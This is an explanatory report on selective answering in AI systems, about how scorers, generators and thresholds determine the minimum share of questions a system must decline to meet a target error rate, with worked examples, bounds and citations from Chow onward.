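# Selection inefficiency: how often an AI system must decline to answer, and how its scorer and generator set the limit

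## Systems that can decline to answer, and how they are measured

In selective answering, an AI system may reply "I don't know" to some questions in order to make fewer mistakes on the rest. How well this works depends on how well some signal separates the system's unreliable answers from its reliable ones. The system usually also declines some questions it would have got right. Selection inefficiency is the share of questions the system declines, so a system that answers 60 of every 100 questions has a selection inefficiency of 40%.

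Engineers have designed machines that can decline to answer since the 1950s. Much of the current research is on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, sorts the reasons a chatbot may decline into three groups: something is wrong with the question, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would violate human values such as safety or privacy. Selection inefficiency is about lack of knowledge. Refusals based on human values fall outside the subject, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may well have the right answer, and more confidence in that answer would be no reason to release it. Unanswerable questions are a borderline case. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of asking for the current time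 in Park Forest Village when the model has no tools to look it up. For counting purposes, the model gets such a question wrong whenever it answers.

### One question, from start to finish

The system has three parts. A generator produces a candidate answer to each question. A scoring function, or scorer, gives the candidate a number that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The third part is a threshold, and if the number falls below it, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three components for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as medical images into categories.

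In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a compact system of this kind around Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Suppose someone enters the question of which river runs through Kraków, and the generator proposes the Vistula. The scorer prompts the model with the question and the candidate answer to judge whether the answer is true or false. It then compares the model's logits for the words "True" and "False". Logits are the raw numbers from which a language model computes the probabilities of the next word. If the logit for "True" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "False", the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this difference z into a score of 0.82.

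The score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean that such answers are right 82% of the time, so Terven and colleagues fit a correction on 500 question-and-answer pairs whose correctness they know. If the correction halves the logit difference and subtracts 0.25, the score drops to 0.62. If the user has set the threshold at 0.65, the system now withholds a correct answer and replies "I don't know".

Other systems use a single model trained to choose between answering and declining, so there is no separate score to inspect. The usual measures still apply because they can be calculated from counts of the system's outputs alone.

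### The quantities

Put N questions to the system. Among the answers it gives, let R be the number of right ones and W the number of wrong ones. Then:

- coverage = (R + W) / N
- selection inefficiency = 1 − coverage
- selective risk = W / (R + W)

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Base accuracy, written *a*, is the share of all N questions that the generator gets right when it answers every one, so at full coverage the selective risk is 1 − *a*. The target error rate, α, is the highest selective risk the user will accept. The goal is to keep selective risk at or below α while declining as few questions as possible.

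Base accuracy and selective risk both depend on what counts as a right answer. Terven and colleagues require the answer to match an entry on a list of accepted answers after some tidying of the text. They checked part of the grading by hand because a valid answer can be missing from the list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, instead use entailment, counting a generated answer as right if the reference answer follows from it. They found that exact matching made their system decline far too often. This is expected because a grader that marks good answers as wrong inflates the measured risk, and the threshold has to rise to compensate.

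### Ten answers and a moving threshold

In an invented example, a system gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, so its base accuracy is 70%. The procedure in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sorts the answers by score and releases them one at a time, highest first. After *i* answers, the selective risk is the number of errors so far divided by *i*, and the coverage is *i* divided by the total number of answers.

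| Threshold | Answer with that score | Coverage | Selection inefficiency | Selective risk | Wrong answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 0% | 100% | 0/0, undefined | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 90% | 0/1 = 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 80% | 0/2 = 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | right | 30% | 70% | 0/3 = 0% | 0% |
| 0.81 | wrong | 40% | 60% | 1/4 = 25% | 10% |
| 0.74 | right | 50% | 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 10% |
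| 0.66 | right | 60% | 40% | 1/6 = 17% | 10% |
| 0.58 | right | 70% | 30% | 1/7 = 14% | 10% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 80% | 20% | 2/8 = 25% | 20% |
| 0.33 | right | 90% | 10% | 2/9 = 22% | 20% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 0% | 3/10 = 30% | 30% |

A user with a target error rate of 15% can set the threshold at 0.58, and the system declines three questions in ten. At a target of 10%, the threshold has to rise to 0.88, and the system declines seven, including four that the generator had answered correctly. The difference is due to the wrong answer that scored 0.81. Once the threshold is low enough to include it, one answer in four is wrong, and it takes three more right answers to lower the error rate to one in seven.

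The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. With a useful scorer, risk generally falls as coverage shrinks, but not necessarily at every step. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.58 to 0.81 raises the error rate among the remaining answers. If the scorer has no information, the curve is flat, because a system that declines at random has the same expected error rate at every coverage. In the example, that rate would be 30%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this flat line as its baseline.

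### Where the terms come from

The option to decline first appeared in research on machines that read characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, considered how a machine should read numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques, when smudges and electrical noise make some of them ambiguous. Chow's design had a channel for each character and one more for "reject". A second paper, in 1970, treated the trade-off between errors and rejects and the rule that gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are known. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's "reject rate" is what this report calls selection inefficiency. Chow noted that rejecting also discards some characters the machine would have read correctly, so the exchange of errors for rejects is seldom one for one. A rejected character could be scanned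 again or sent to a human inspector.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) introduced the term "risk-coverage trade-off" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They objected that researchers had added reject mechanisms to many learning methods without working out which combinations of risk and coverage are attainable. They wanted a user to be able to request a specific error rate, such as 2%, and find out whether it can be met and at what coverage.

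Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced the term "selection efficiency" in work on language models. They used it to compare systems at the same level of risk, where a system with a better scorer declines less often and is in that sense more efficient. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) defines selection efficiency as the share of questions answered, and selection inefficiency as the share of rounds that end in "I don't know". Its system learns from users' reactions as questions arrive. Both papers also call selective risk the false discovery rate, a term from statistics.

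The name "selection inefficiency" is slightly misleading, because the measure counts correct refusals as well as unnecessary ones. At a threshold of 0.58 in the table, the system declines three questions. The generator was wrong on two of them, so only one refusal was unnecessary, but the measure counts all three.

### Wrong answers out of what?

Chow's error rate and El-Yaniv and Wiener's risk have different denominators. In Chow's accounts, correct recognitions, errors and rejects add up to 100% of everything the machine was shown, so the error rate is the last column of the table. El-Yaniv and Wiener average only over the cases the system accepts, which gives the selective risk. One formula connects the two:

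wrong answers over all questions = coverage × selective risk

At a fixed coverage, it hardly matters whether errors are measured as a share of the answers given or of all questions, because lowering one lowers the other. The choice matters a great deal when coverage can change. With its original scorer, the system of Terven and colleagues answered 20.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong (both figures combine two thresholds). The wrong answers made up only 4.6% of all the questions, but someone who has received an answer should care about the 23.0%.

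Traub and colleagues call the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly "generalized risk". They say selective risk suits a patient whose scan the system has accepted and who wants to know the chance that the result is wrong, while generalized risk suits a developer comparing whole systems before anyone knows which cases they will accept. Yadkori and colleagues coined the term "conformal abstention" for setting the threshold from data with a statistical guarantee. Lee, Jung and Park point out that this guarantee bounds an error rate without dividing by coverage. A system can therefore meet a guarantee that at most 5% of all questions will receive a wrong answer while answering only 10% of them and getting half of those wrong.

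A system that always declines gets none of the questions wrong, so its error rate over all questions is zero, a perfect result. Its selective risk is 0/0, which Terven and colleagues leave undefined. Others assign it a value by convention, anywhere from zero to 100%. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that rejecting everything trivially achieves zero risk, although their own formula divides by coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set the accuracy of an empty set of answers to zero, which means a risk of 100%. Lee, Jung and Park set the risk to the target, α, so a system that never answers meets the target exactly. None of this matters much if coverage is reported alongside the error rate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* calls for the same reporting in public rankings of models, because a ranking with a system that never answers at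 the top may be correct by its own scoring rule but is useless as a guide to what models can do.

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to one number, the area under it, which is roughly the average of the selective-risk column. For the ten answers it is 15.3%. Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to errors with very high scores, and the table supports this. Moving the wrong answer in fourth place to first, with nothing else changed, more than doubles the average, to 33.7%, but raises the average of the last column only from 11% to 14%. When Traub and colleagues used the second kind of average instead of the first on six data sets, the ranking of scoring methods changed substantially on five. Neither average can be used to find how much a system must decline to meet a particular α, which has to be read from a single point on the curve.

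### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two largely unrelated ways. It is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of answers with that score that are right, so 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The scores in the table have a ROC AUC of 0.76, because the right answer scores higher in 16 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

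Here are two other scorers for the same ten answers:

| Scorer | Score for each of the 7 right answers | Score for each of the 3 wrong answers | ROC AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Scorer A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold, because any threshold releases either all ten or none. Scorer B is very poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.015 releases only the seven right answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a scorer's number and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and A's is much lower than B's. Terven and colleagues warn that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right from wrong, so an improvement in it does not show which of the two improved.

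How much a system must decline depends on how its scores rank the answers, not on the scores' values. If every score and threshold in the ten-answer table were halved, every row would come out the same. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states the general result that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the accuracy of the selected answers at a given coverage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that such transformations also leave area measures unchanged, so they do not measure calibration. Many common calibration methods are transformations of this type. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that these methods do little to improve a system that declines, because they rarely change the order of the answers.

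Calibration does help users choose a threshold. A user who wants to see only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right can set it to 0.65 if the scores are calibrated, and otherwise has to find the matching number by experiment. In the Kraków example, a threshold of 0.85 on the raw scores would have produced the same decision on every question as 0.65 on the corrected scores. The raw score of 0.82 would have passed at 0.65, where the corrected score of 0.62 failed, only because the threshold had not been adjusted to match the raw scores.

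## The least a system must decline when its generator is fixed

Declining removes answers from the output and never adds a correct one. If the generator gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the system can give at most 800 right answers, whatever its scorer or threshold. We can use this limit to calculate a minimum amount of declining for any target error rate.

### The perfect-ordering limit

Suppose a system answers a share *c* of the questions and keeps its selective risk at or below α. At least 1 − α of its answers are then right, so right answers make up at least *c* × (1 − α) of all questions. They cannot make up more than the base accuracy, *a*. Therefore *c* × (1 − α) ≤ *a*, and dividing by 1 − α gives:

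- coverage ≤ *a* / (1 − α)
- selection inefficiency ≥ 1 − *a* / (1 − α)

The perfect-ordering limit is the least a system must decline when its generator is fixed. A scorer reaches this limit if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the base accuracy is 1 − α or higher, the system need not decline anything.

| Base accuracy | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
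| 60% | 33.3% | 36.8% | 39.4% | 40% |
| 80% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 5% |

The table gives the smallest possible selection inefficiency. At a target error rate of 5%, a system whose generator has a base accuracy of 80% must decline at least 15.8% of questions, and one whose generator has a base accuracy of 60% must decline at least 36.8%. Stricter targets raise these minimums only a little, because a system whose scorer could identify every wrong answer would never need to decline any other questions.

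With 1,000 questions, a base accuracy of 80% and a 5% error target, the system at the limit releases 842 answers, 42 of them wrong, for an inefficiency of 15.8%. It releases the wrong answers only because coverage counts every answer and the target allows some errors. A perfect scorer could withhold them and give the same 800 right answers with no errors, at an inefficiency of 20%. So 15.8% is a lower bound on inefficiency, but no one would want to build a system that reaches it this way.

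*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the same floor and applies it to language models that pick out names in text. At a target α of 10%, a model with 72 billion parameters and an average loss of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, and a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 42% must withhold at least 35.6%. The formula also allows for partial credit. If the worst possible output has a loss of *M* < 1, the floor rises to (average loss − α) / (*M* − α), because withholding an output removes at most *M* of loss instead of 1. With *M* at 0.5, the larger model's floor would be 35%.

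Rabanser and Papernot present the limit as a curve of accuracy against coverage. Accuracy can be 100% until coverage reaches *a*, and after that it is at most *a* divided by coverage. They add that the curve assumes no "Bayes noise", meaning no questions that are ambiguous given the information in the input. Most real question sets contain some ambiguous questions of this kind.

### Knowing the odds but not the outcome

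Suppose Chow's machine for reading numerals is given a smudge whose shape comes from a 3 in 80% of cases and from an 8 in the other 20%. If the machine reads it as a 3, it is right 80% of the time. Nothing in the image distinguishes the cases where this reading is right from those where it is wrong, so the best a scorer can do is assign the answer an 80% chance of being correct.

The probability-ranking limit is the highest coverage a scorer can reach when it has the exact probability that each answer is correct. This limit depends on the information available to the scorer. A second scan of the cheque might settle whether the numeral is a 3, so a scorer with both scans would have probabilities closer to 0 or 1. More information moves the limit towards the perfect-ordering limit, but never past it.

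If the probabilities are available, the best policy is to decline when the probability of being correct falls below a cut-off. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this rule. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, declining a penalty of *k* and a right answer no penalty, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. Declining carries a smaller penalty whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *k*, so the cut-off is 1 − *k*.

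Chow's machine always chose the most probable character, but his argument holds for any fixed model. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss of the model's output is at least the loss assigned to rejecting. The proof is short because each question contributes separately to the total loss, so the best decision on one does not depend on the others.

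The cut-off for answering depends only on the ratio of the penalty for declining to the penalty for an error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015), a paper on discarding measurement results in quantum physics, gives the cut-off as 1 minus this ratio. If an error is five times as bad as declining, the system should answer when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

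### Each further error costs more to remove

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, express the results of Chow's rule as two integrals. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of questions on which the generator has probability *p* of being right, and let *t* be the cut-off. Then:

- share declined, *R*(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*p*) d*p*, for *p* from 0 to *t*
- wrong answers over all questions, *E*(*t*) = ∫ (1 − *p*) *f*(*p*) d*p*, for *p* from *t* to 1

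If the cut-off *t* rises slightly, each newly declined question had a chance of about 1 − *t* of receiving a wrong answer. The error rate over all questions therefore falls by 1 − *t* for each unit increase in the fraction declined, which is Chow's relation between errors and rejects. At a cut-off of 0.5, the system declines two more questions for each error it removes. At 0.9 it declines ten, and at 0.99 a hundred.

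The pattern is easy to see with a "smooth generator", whose probability of being right is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its base accuracy is 75%.

| Cut-off | Declined | Wrong answers over all questions | Errors removed since the previous row, per 100 questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | – | 25% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 16% | 9 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 9% | 7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 4% | 5 | 10% |
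| 0.9 | 80% | 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | undefined |

Every row declines another 20 questions in 100. The first 20 remove nine errors and the last 20 remove one.

Chow also pointed out that the relation above can be used to calculate the error rate without an answer key, from the reject rate (the share of questions the system declines) at every cut-off. This works only if the probabilities are the true ones.

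The same reasoning limits how many questions a system can decline at a given cut-off *t*. Every declined question had a chance of at least 1 − *t* of being wrong, and a generator with base accuracy *a* gets only 1 − *a* of all questions wrong. The share declined is therefore at most (1 − *a*) / (1 − *t*), which is Hellman and Raviv's bound. With a base accuracy of 95% and a cut-off of 0.8, the system declines at most a quarter of the questions.

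### The best rule for a target error rate

Chow's rule requires a cost of declining, which can be hard to set, for instance when errors and rejections have costs in different units. A user may instead specify a maximum error rate, such as 5%. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek therefore looked for the rule that answers the most questions while keeping selective risk at or below a target. They proved that a cut-off on the probability of being correct is optimal here too, with a random choice between answering and declining for questions exactly at the cut-off. The result holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one.

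No rule can do better than answering the questions the system is most likely to get right. Suppose a system answers some questions on which it has a 70% chance of being right and declines an equal number on which it has an 80% chance. If it swapped the two groups, it would answer just as many questions with a lower error rate, and it could then answer more before the error rate returned to its original level. Such swaps remain possible until the system is at least as likely to be right on every question it answers as on any it declines.

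The cut-off can be found by releasing answers in order, as in the ten-answer example but using true probabilities instead of scores, and stopping before the average chance of error exceeds the target. Because the target applies to the average, individual answers may be riskier. At a 5% target, the smooth generator's cut-off is 0.9, so some of the answers it releases have nearly a 10% chance of being wrong, balanced by others that are almost certain to be right.

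The random choice matters when many questions share one probability. Accepting the whole group may miss the target, while declining all of it leaves some of the allowed errors unused, so the best rule accepts a random fraction. If the probabilities vary continuously, as the smooth generator's do, the share of questions exactly at the cut-off is zero and the system does not need to randomise.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek's theorem shows that, with the same generator and the same information, no rule for declining can beat the limit set by ranking answers by their true probability of being correct. This ranking is harder to use in practice because the true probabilities are rarely available, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule can stop being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

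### Two generators with the same accuracy

A second generator, the split generator, has the same 75% base accuracy as the smooth generator. It is certain to be right on 60% of questions. On the remaining 40% it guesses, and each guess has a 37.5% chance of being right. Its base accuracy is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75.

At a 5% target, the perfect-ordering limit is the same for both: 1 − 0.75/0.95, or 21.1%. Their probability-ranking limits are very different.

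For the smooth generator, answers above a cut-off *t* have an average probability of (1 + *t*)/2 of being right. This average is 0.95 when *t* = 0.9. A fifth of the range from 0.5 to 1 lies above 0.9, so the system has to decline 80% of questions.

With the split generator, the system can release all the certain answers and some guesses before its selective risk reaches 0.05. If it releases guesses on a share *x* of all questions, the selective risk is 0.625*x* / (0.6 + *x*), which equals 0.05 when *x* = 0.052. The system then releases a random 13% of the guesses, so it answers 65.2% of questions and declines 34.8%.

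| Target error rate | Perfect-ordering limit, both generators | Smooth generator declines | Split generator declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3% | 20% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 60% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 80% | 34.8% |
| 1% | 24.2% | 96% | 39.0% |

The gap widens as the target gets stricter. A system with the split generator never has to decline more than 40% of questions, because many of that generator's answers carry no risk, whereas almost all of the smooth generator's answers carry some. At the 5% target, a system with the smooth generator withholds 56 right answers per 100 questions and gives 19, while one with the split generator withholds 13 and gives 62.

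Base accuracy is the average probability that an answer is right. The share of questions a system must decline to reach a low error rate also depends on how widely the probabilities spread around that average. If every answer had exactly a 75% chance of being right, any selection of answers would have an expected error rate of 25%, and a 5% target would mean declining everything. If every probability were 0 or 1, the system would reach the perfect-ordering limit of 21.1%. Two generators of equal accuracy can fall anywhere between these extremes. A less accurate generator can even need to decline fewer questions than a more accurate one. For example, a generator that is certain to be right on 65% of questions and certain to be wrong on the rest needs to decline only 31.6% at the 5% target. A generator's value to its user also depends on the benefit of right answers and the harm from mistakes.

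When the system with the split generator maximizes coverage, it releases guesses that are wrong 62.5% of the time, although it still meets its 5% error target overall. Per 1,000 questions, these guesses add about 20 right answers and 33 wrong ones. Under Chow's rule with explicit penalties, the system would withhold all of them unless the penalty for an error were at most 1.6 times the penalty for declining. A user who cares about each answer would probably prefer that the system decline the full 40% and make no errors.

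*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* divides the declining above its floor into a "dispersion gap", which depends only on the distribution of losses, and an "ordering gap", which depends on the score. The dispersion gap is always zero when every answer is simply right or wrong, so the smooth generator's entire excess, from 21.1% to 80%, counts as ordering gap. Because the scorer in this example already has the exact probabilities, a large ordering gap does not prove that a better scorer is possible with the same information.

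### When the generator comes from a limited class

The calculations so far treat the generator as fixed. In machine learning, a program usually chooses the generator from a class of candidate rules, such as the straight lines that divide a plane into two regions. The program has only a limited number of training examples, so it may not choose the best rule in the class.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) proved that a learner can avoid this loss on the questions it answers if it may decline the others. The learner first finds the rule with the fewest training errors. It then collects every rule in the class whose training error rate is within a certain margin of that rule's. The margin is wide enough that the collection very probably includes the best rule, although the learner cannot tell which one it is. The learner answers a question only if all the rules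 in the collection agree. On those questions it gives the same answers as the best rule, so the two have the same error rate on them.

Their guarantee on coverage has the form

coverage ≥ 1 − *B*θ(4σ)^β

Here σ is an allowance for sampling error, which is larger for richer classes and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly disagreement spreads as the collection expands to include worse rules. *B* and β describe how closely rules with near-best error rates agree with the best rule. The theorem requires this agreement because if almost equally good rules gave very different answers, the collection would agree on little.

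The guaranteed coverage grows slowly with the number of training examples. For straight lines in a plane, with 100,000 training examples and at 95% confidence, the margin is still 11.5 percentage points of training error. Even if *B*, θ and β all equal 1, the formula guarantees only 77% coverage. This is a lower bound, so actual coverage may be higher.

Under the theorem, the class of rules limits what declining can achieve. If the best straight line is wrong on 20% of the questions where the collection agrees, the learner is wrong on 20% of them too. Declining in this way makes up for a shortage of training data, but not for the lack of a good rule in the class. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the result "weakly optimal" because another rule in the class might do better on the answered questions than the rule that is best overall.

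El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper treated the easier case in which some rule in the class is never wrong. There, the learner answers only when all the rules that fit the training data agree, so it never makes a mistake. For a finite class, the upper bound on how often it declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, and no other strategy that guarantees zero error answers more questions. Infinite classes have no such general bound. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of questions on which any learner that chooses among linear rules and must guarantee zero error has to decline every question.

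Finding the rule with the fewest training errors is computationally hard, so El-Yaniv and Wiener used an approximation in their 2011 experiments. For each case, they retrained a linear classifier while forcing it to give the opposite answer, and measured how much its training error rose. If the rise was small, the data fit both answers almost equally well, and the system declined. On the Pima data set, a standard medical diagnosis problem, the usual method of declining cases close to the dividing line did not bring the error rate below 8% at any coverage. With the retraining method, the error rate fell steadily to zero as coverage shrank.

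## What an imperfect scorer adds to the cost

The limits so far assume the scorer has either the outcome of every answer or its exact probability of being right. Real scorers have neither, so they pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones. At a given threshold, let *T* be the share of the generator's right answers that pass and *F* the share of its wrong answers that pass. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.58 passes six of the seven right answers and one of the three wrong ones, so *T* is 86% and *F* is 33%.

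### How well the scorer has to separate

Right answers that pass make up a share *aT* of all questions, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *a*)*F*. Therefore:

- coverage = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*
- selective risk = (1 − *a*)*F* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same fraction for rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps answering one question until the scorer accepts an answer. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of answers the scorer accepts. A stricter threshold therefore increases computing time, whereas in selective answering it increases the number of declined questions.

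Requiring the selective risk to be at most α and rearranging gives a condition on the scorer:

*T* / *F* ≥ (1 − *a*)(1 − α) / (*a*α)

The condition is easier to follow in odds. A generator with a base accuracy of 80% gives four right answers for every wrong one, or odds of 4 to 1. A 5% error target requires odds of 19 to 1. Applying the threshold multiplies the odds by *T*/*F*, so *T*/*F* must be at least 19/4, or 4.75. A 1% target requires odds of 99 to 1, so *T*/*F* must be at least 24.75.

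| Base accuracy | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 12.7 | 66.0 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 4.75 | 24.75 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| 95% | none needed | 1.0 | 5.2 |

The table gives the smallest *T*/*F* that meets each target. A ratio of 1 means the scorer does not have to separate right from wrong answers. Lowering the target from 5% to 1% barely changes the perfect-ordering limit but makes the required ratio about five times as large.

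If the system meets its target exactly, right answers make up a share 1 − α of the answers it gives. So *aT* = (1 − α) × coverage, and

coverage = *T* × *a* / (1 − α)

This coverage is the perfect-ordering limit multiplied by *T*. The extra declining comes entirely from right answers that the threshold must block to make *F* small enough. With a base accuracy of 80% and a target error rate of 5%, perfect ordering would allow 84.2% coverage. If the scorer has to block half the right answers to bring *F* down to 10.5%, coverage falls to 42.1%.

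Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the scorer with the smallest *F* for each *T*. This scorer ranks questions by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such questions are among the generator's right answers divided by how common they are among its wrong ones. Multiplying this ratio by *a*/(1 − *a*) gives the odds that the answer is right, so the ratio puts questions in the same order as the true probability of being right, and the lemma gives the same probability-ranking limit. The true ratio is not available in practice, so Heng and Soh approximate it by comparing a new input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong.

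### The lowest error rate within reach

Some scorers cannot meet a strict target at any coverage. Suppose *T*/*F* never exceeds some number *L*, whatever the threshold. Dividing the top and bottom of the risk formula by *F* gives

selective risk ≥ (1 − *a*) / (*aL* + 1 − *a*)

For example, if a scorer gives its top score to 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and never reaches a higher ratio at lower thresholds, then *L* is 3. With a base accuracy of 80%, a system that releases only the top-scored answers declines 74% of questions, and 7.7% of the answers it gives are still wrong. A stricter threshold would release nothing, and declining some of the top-scored answers at random would not lower the error rate, because *T* and *F* would shrink in proportion. The system therefore cannot meet a 5% error target unless it declines every question.

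Ties at the top of the scale occur with current language models, including GPT-5.4. They also affect how researchers draw risk-coverage curves. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages the risk over random orderings of tied examples so the result does not depend on their order in the data.

With the same scorer and a base accuracy of 90%, the floor drops to 3.6%. The 5% target can be met once the base accuracy passes 86.4%. This calculation assumes that *T* and *F* stay the same when the generator changes, which is doubtful. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, finds that verifiers (scorers that check answers) accept a larger share of wrong answers from more capable generators on three sets of programming problems. If the scorer gave the top score to 22.5% of the better generator's wrong answers instead of 10%, the floor would return to 7.7%. For verifiers that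 give scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to the calibration of the threshold, so a user may be able to undo some of it by setting a stricter threshold, but not when the wrong answers already share the top score.

The floor also applies when a system generates many candidate answers to a question and submits the one with the highest score. Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submitted answer is right approaches the share of right answers in the highest score group the candidates reach.

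A majority vote among several AI judges raises the best attainable accuracy only if it raises *T*/*F*. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4. If the vote accepts 88% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the ratio falls to about 3.5. This can happen because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Majority voting lowered the best attainable accuracy on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

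The ROC curve plots *T* against *F* for every threshold. If the curve flattens steadily from the origin, *L* is its slope at the origin, where the threshold is strictest. Dorner and colleagues prove that this slope determines the accuracy that rejection sampling approaches as the threshold tightens. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the floor is zero.

They also prove that results at loose thresholds do not determine results at strict ones. Even if the ROC curve flattens steadily and accuracy is still rising at the strictest threshold tested, accuracy could stop rising beyond that point or reach 100%. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two verifiers gave similar accuracy at first and then diverged. A developer who has tested a system only at error rates around 15% therefore has little basis for promising 1%. Testing at strict thresholds is also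 harder because few answers pass, so each error changes the measured error rate a lot.

### Equal ROC AUC, different amounts of declining

The ROC AUC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. It averages over the whole ROC curve, so it does not determine *L* or the coverage at a given target. The three invented scorers below each sort answers into a high group and a low group. The base accuracy is 80%, and the system may release a random part of a group.

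| | Scorer C | Scorer D | Scorer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the high group (*T*) | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong answers in the high group (*F*) | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| ROC AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lowest possible selective risk | 7.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Declined at a 17% target | 41% | 44% | 4% |
| Declined at a 15% target | 54% | 57% | out of reach |
| Declined at a 5% target | out of reach | 80% | out of reach |

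Scorer E identifies a fifth of the wrong answers but can't distinguish among the remaining answers. It is excellent for lowering the error rate from 20% to 17%, but it can't reach 15%. Scorer D identifies a fifth of the right answers and is the only one of the three that can meet a 5% error target.

Traub and colleagues show that the ROC AUC and the base accuracy together determine the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, averaged over every coverage from 0 to 100%. That average is 8.4% for C, D and E. But a user with a target error rate works at one coverage, where the share can differ widely among the three. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the related point that methods with equal ROC AUC values can differ in how concentrated their errors are among the highest-scored predictions.

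Traub and colleagues also describe a real case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One method had higher accuracy and a higher ROC AUC than another, but a larger area under its risk-coverage curve, because a few of its errors had very high scores. The top 27% of its predictions contained four of its 446 errors. With 10,000 test photographs, that is an error rate of about 0.15% among those predictions, so the four errors would matter only to a user with a very strict target. Those photographs were also ambiguous or mislabeled, so part of an apparent floor can come from the test labels.

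The ROC AUC also depends on which answers are compared. Iyengar reports 0.79 for a verifier of software repairs when comparing answers across all tasks, but 0.75 within single tasks, because the verifier tends to give higher scores on easier tasks. This tendency helps a system that declines, because it has to tell questions it can answer from questions it cannot, but it doesn't help a system choose among several answers to one question.

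### Recalibration

As the first section explained, recalibration that strictly preserves the order of the scores does not change which answers the system gives at a given coverage. It therefore does not change any pair of *T* and *F*, the floor, or the coverage at each target. In the earlier example with a base accuracy of 80%, the answers with the top score are right 92.3% of the time. If the scorer labels them 0.99, recalibration can correct the label to 0.923. This shows the user that a 5% target is out of reach, but does not make it achievable.

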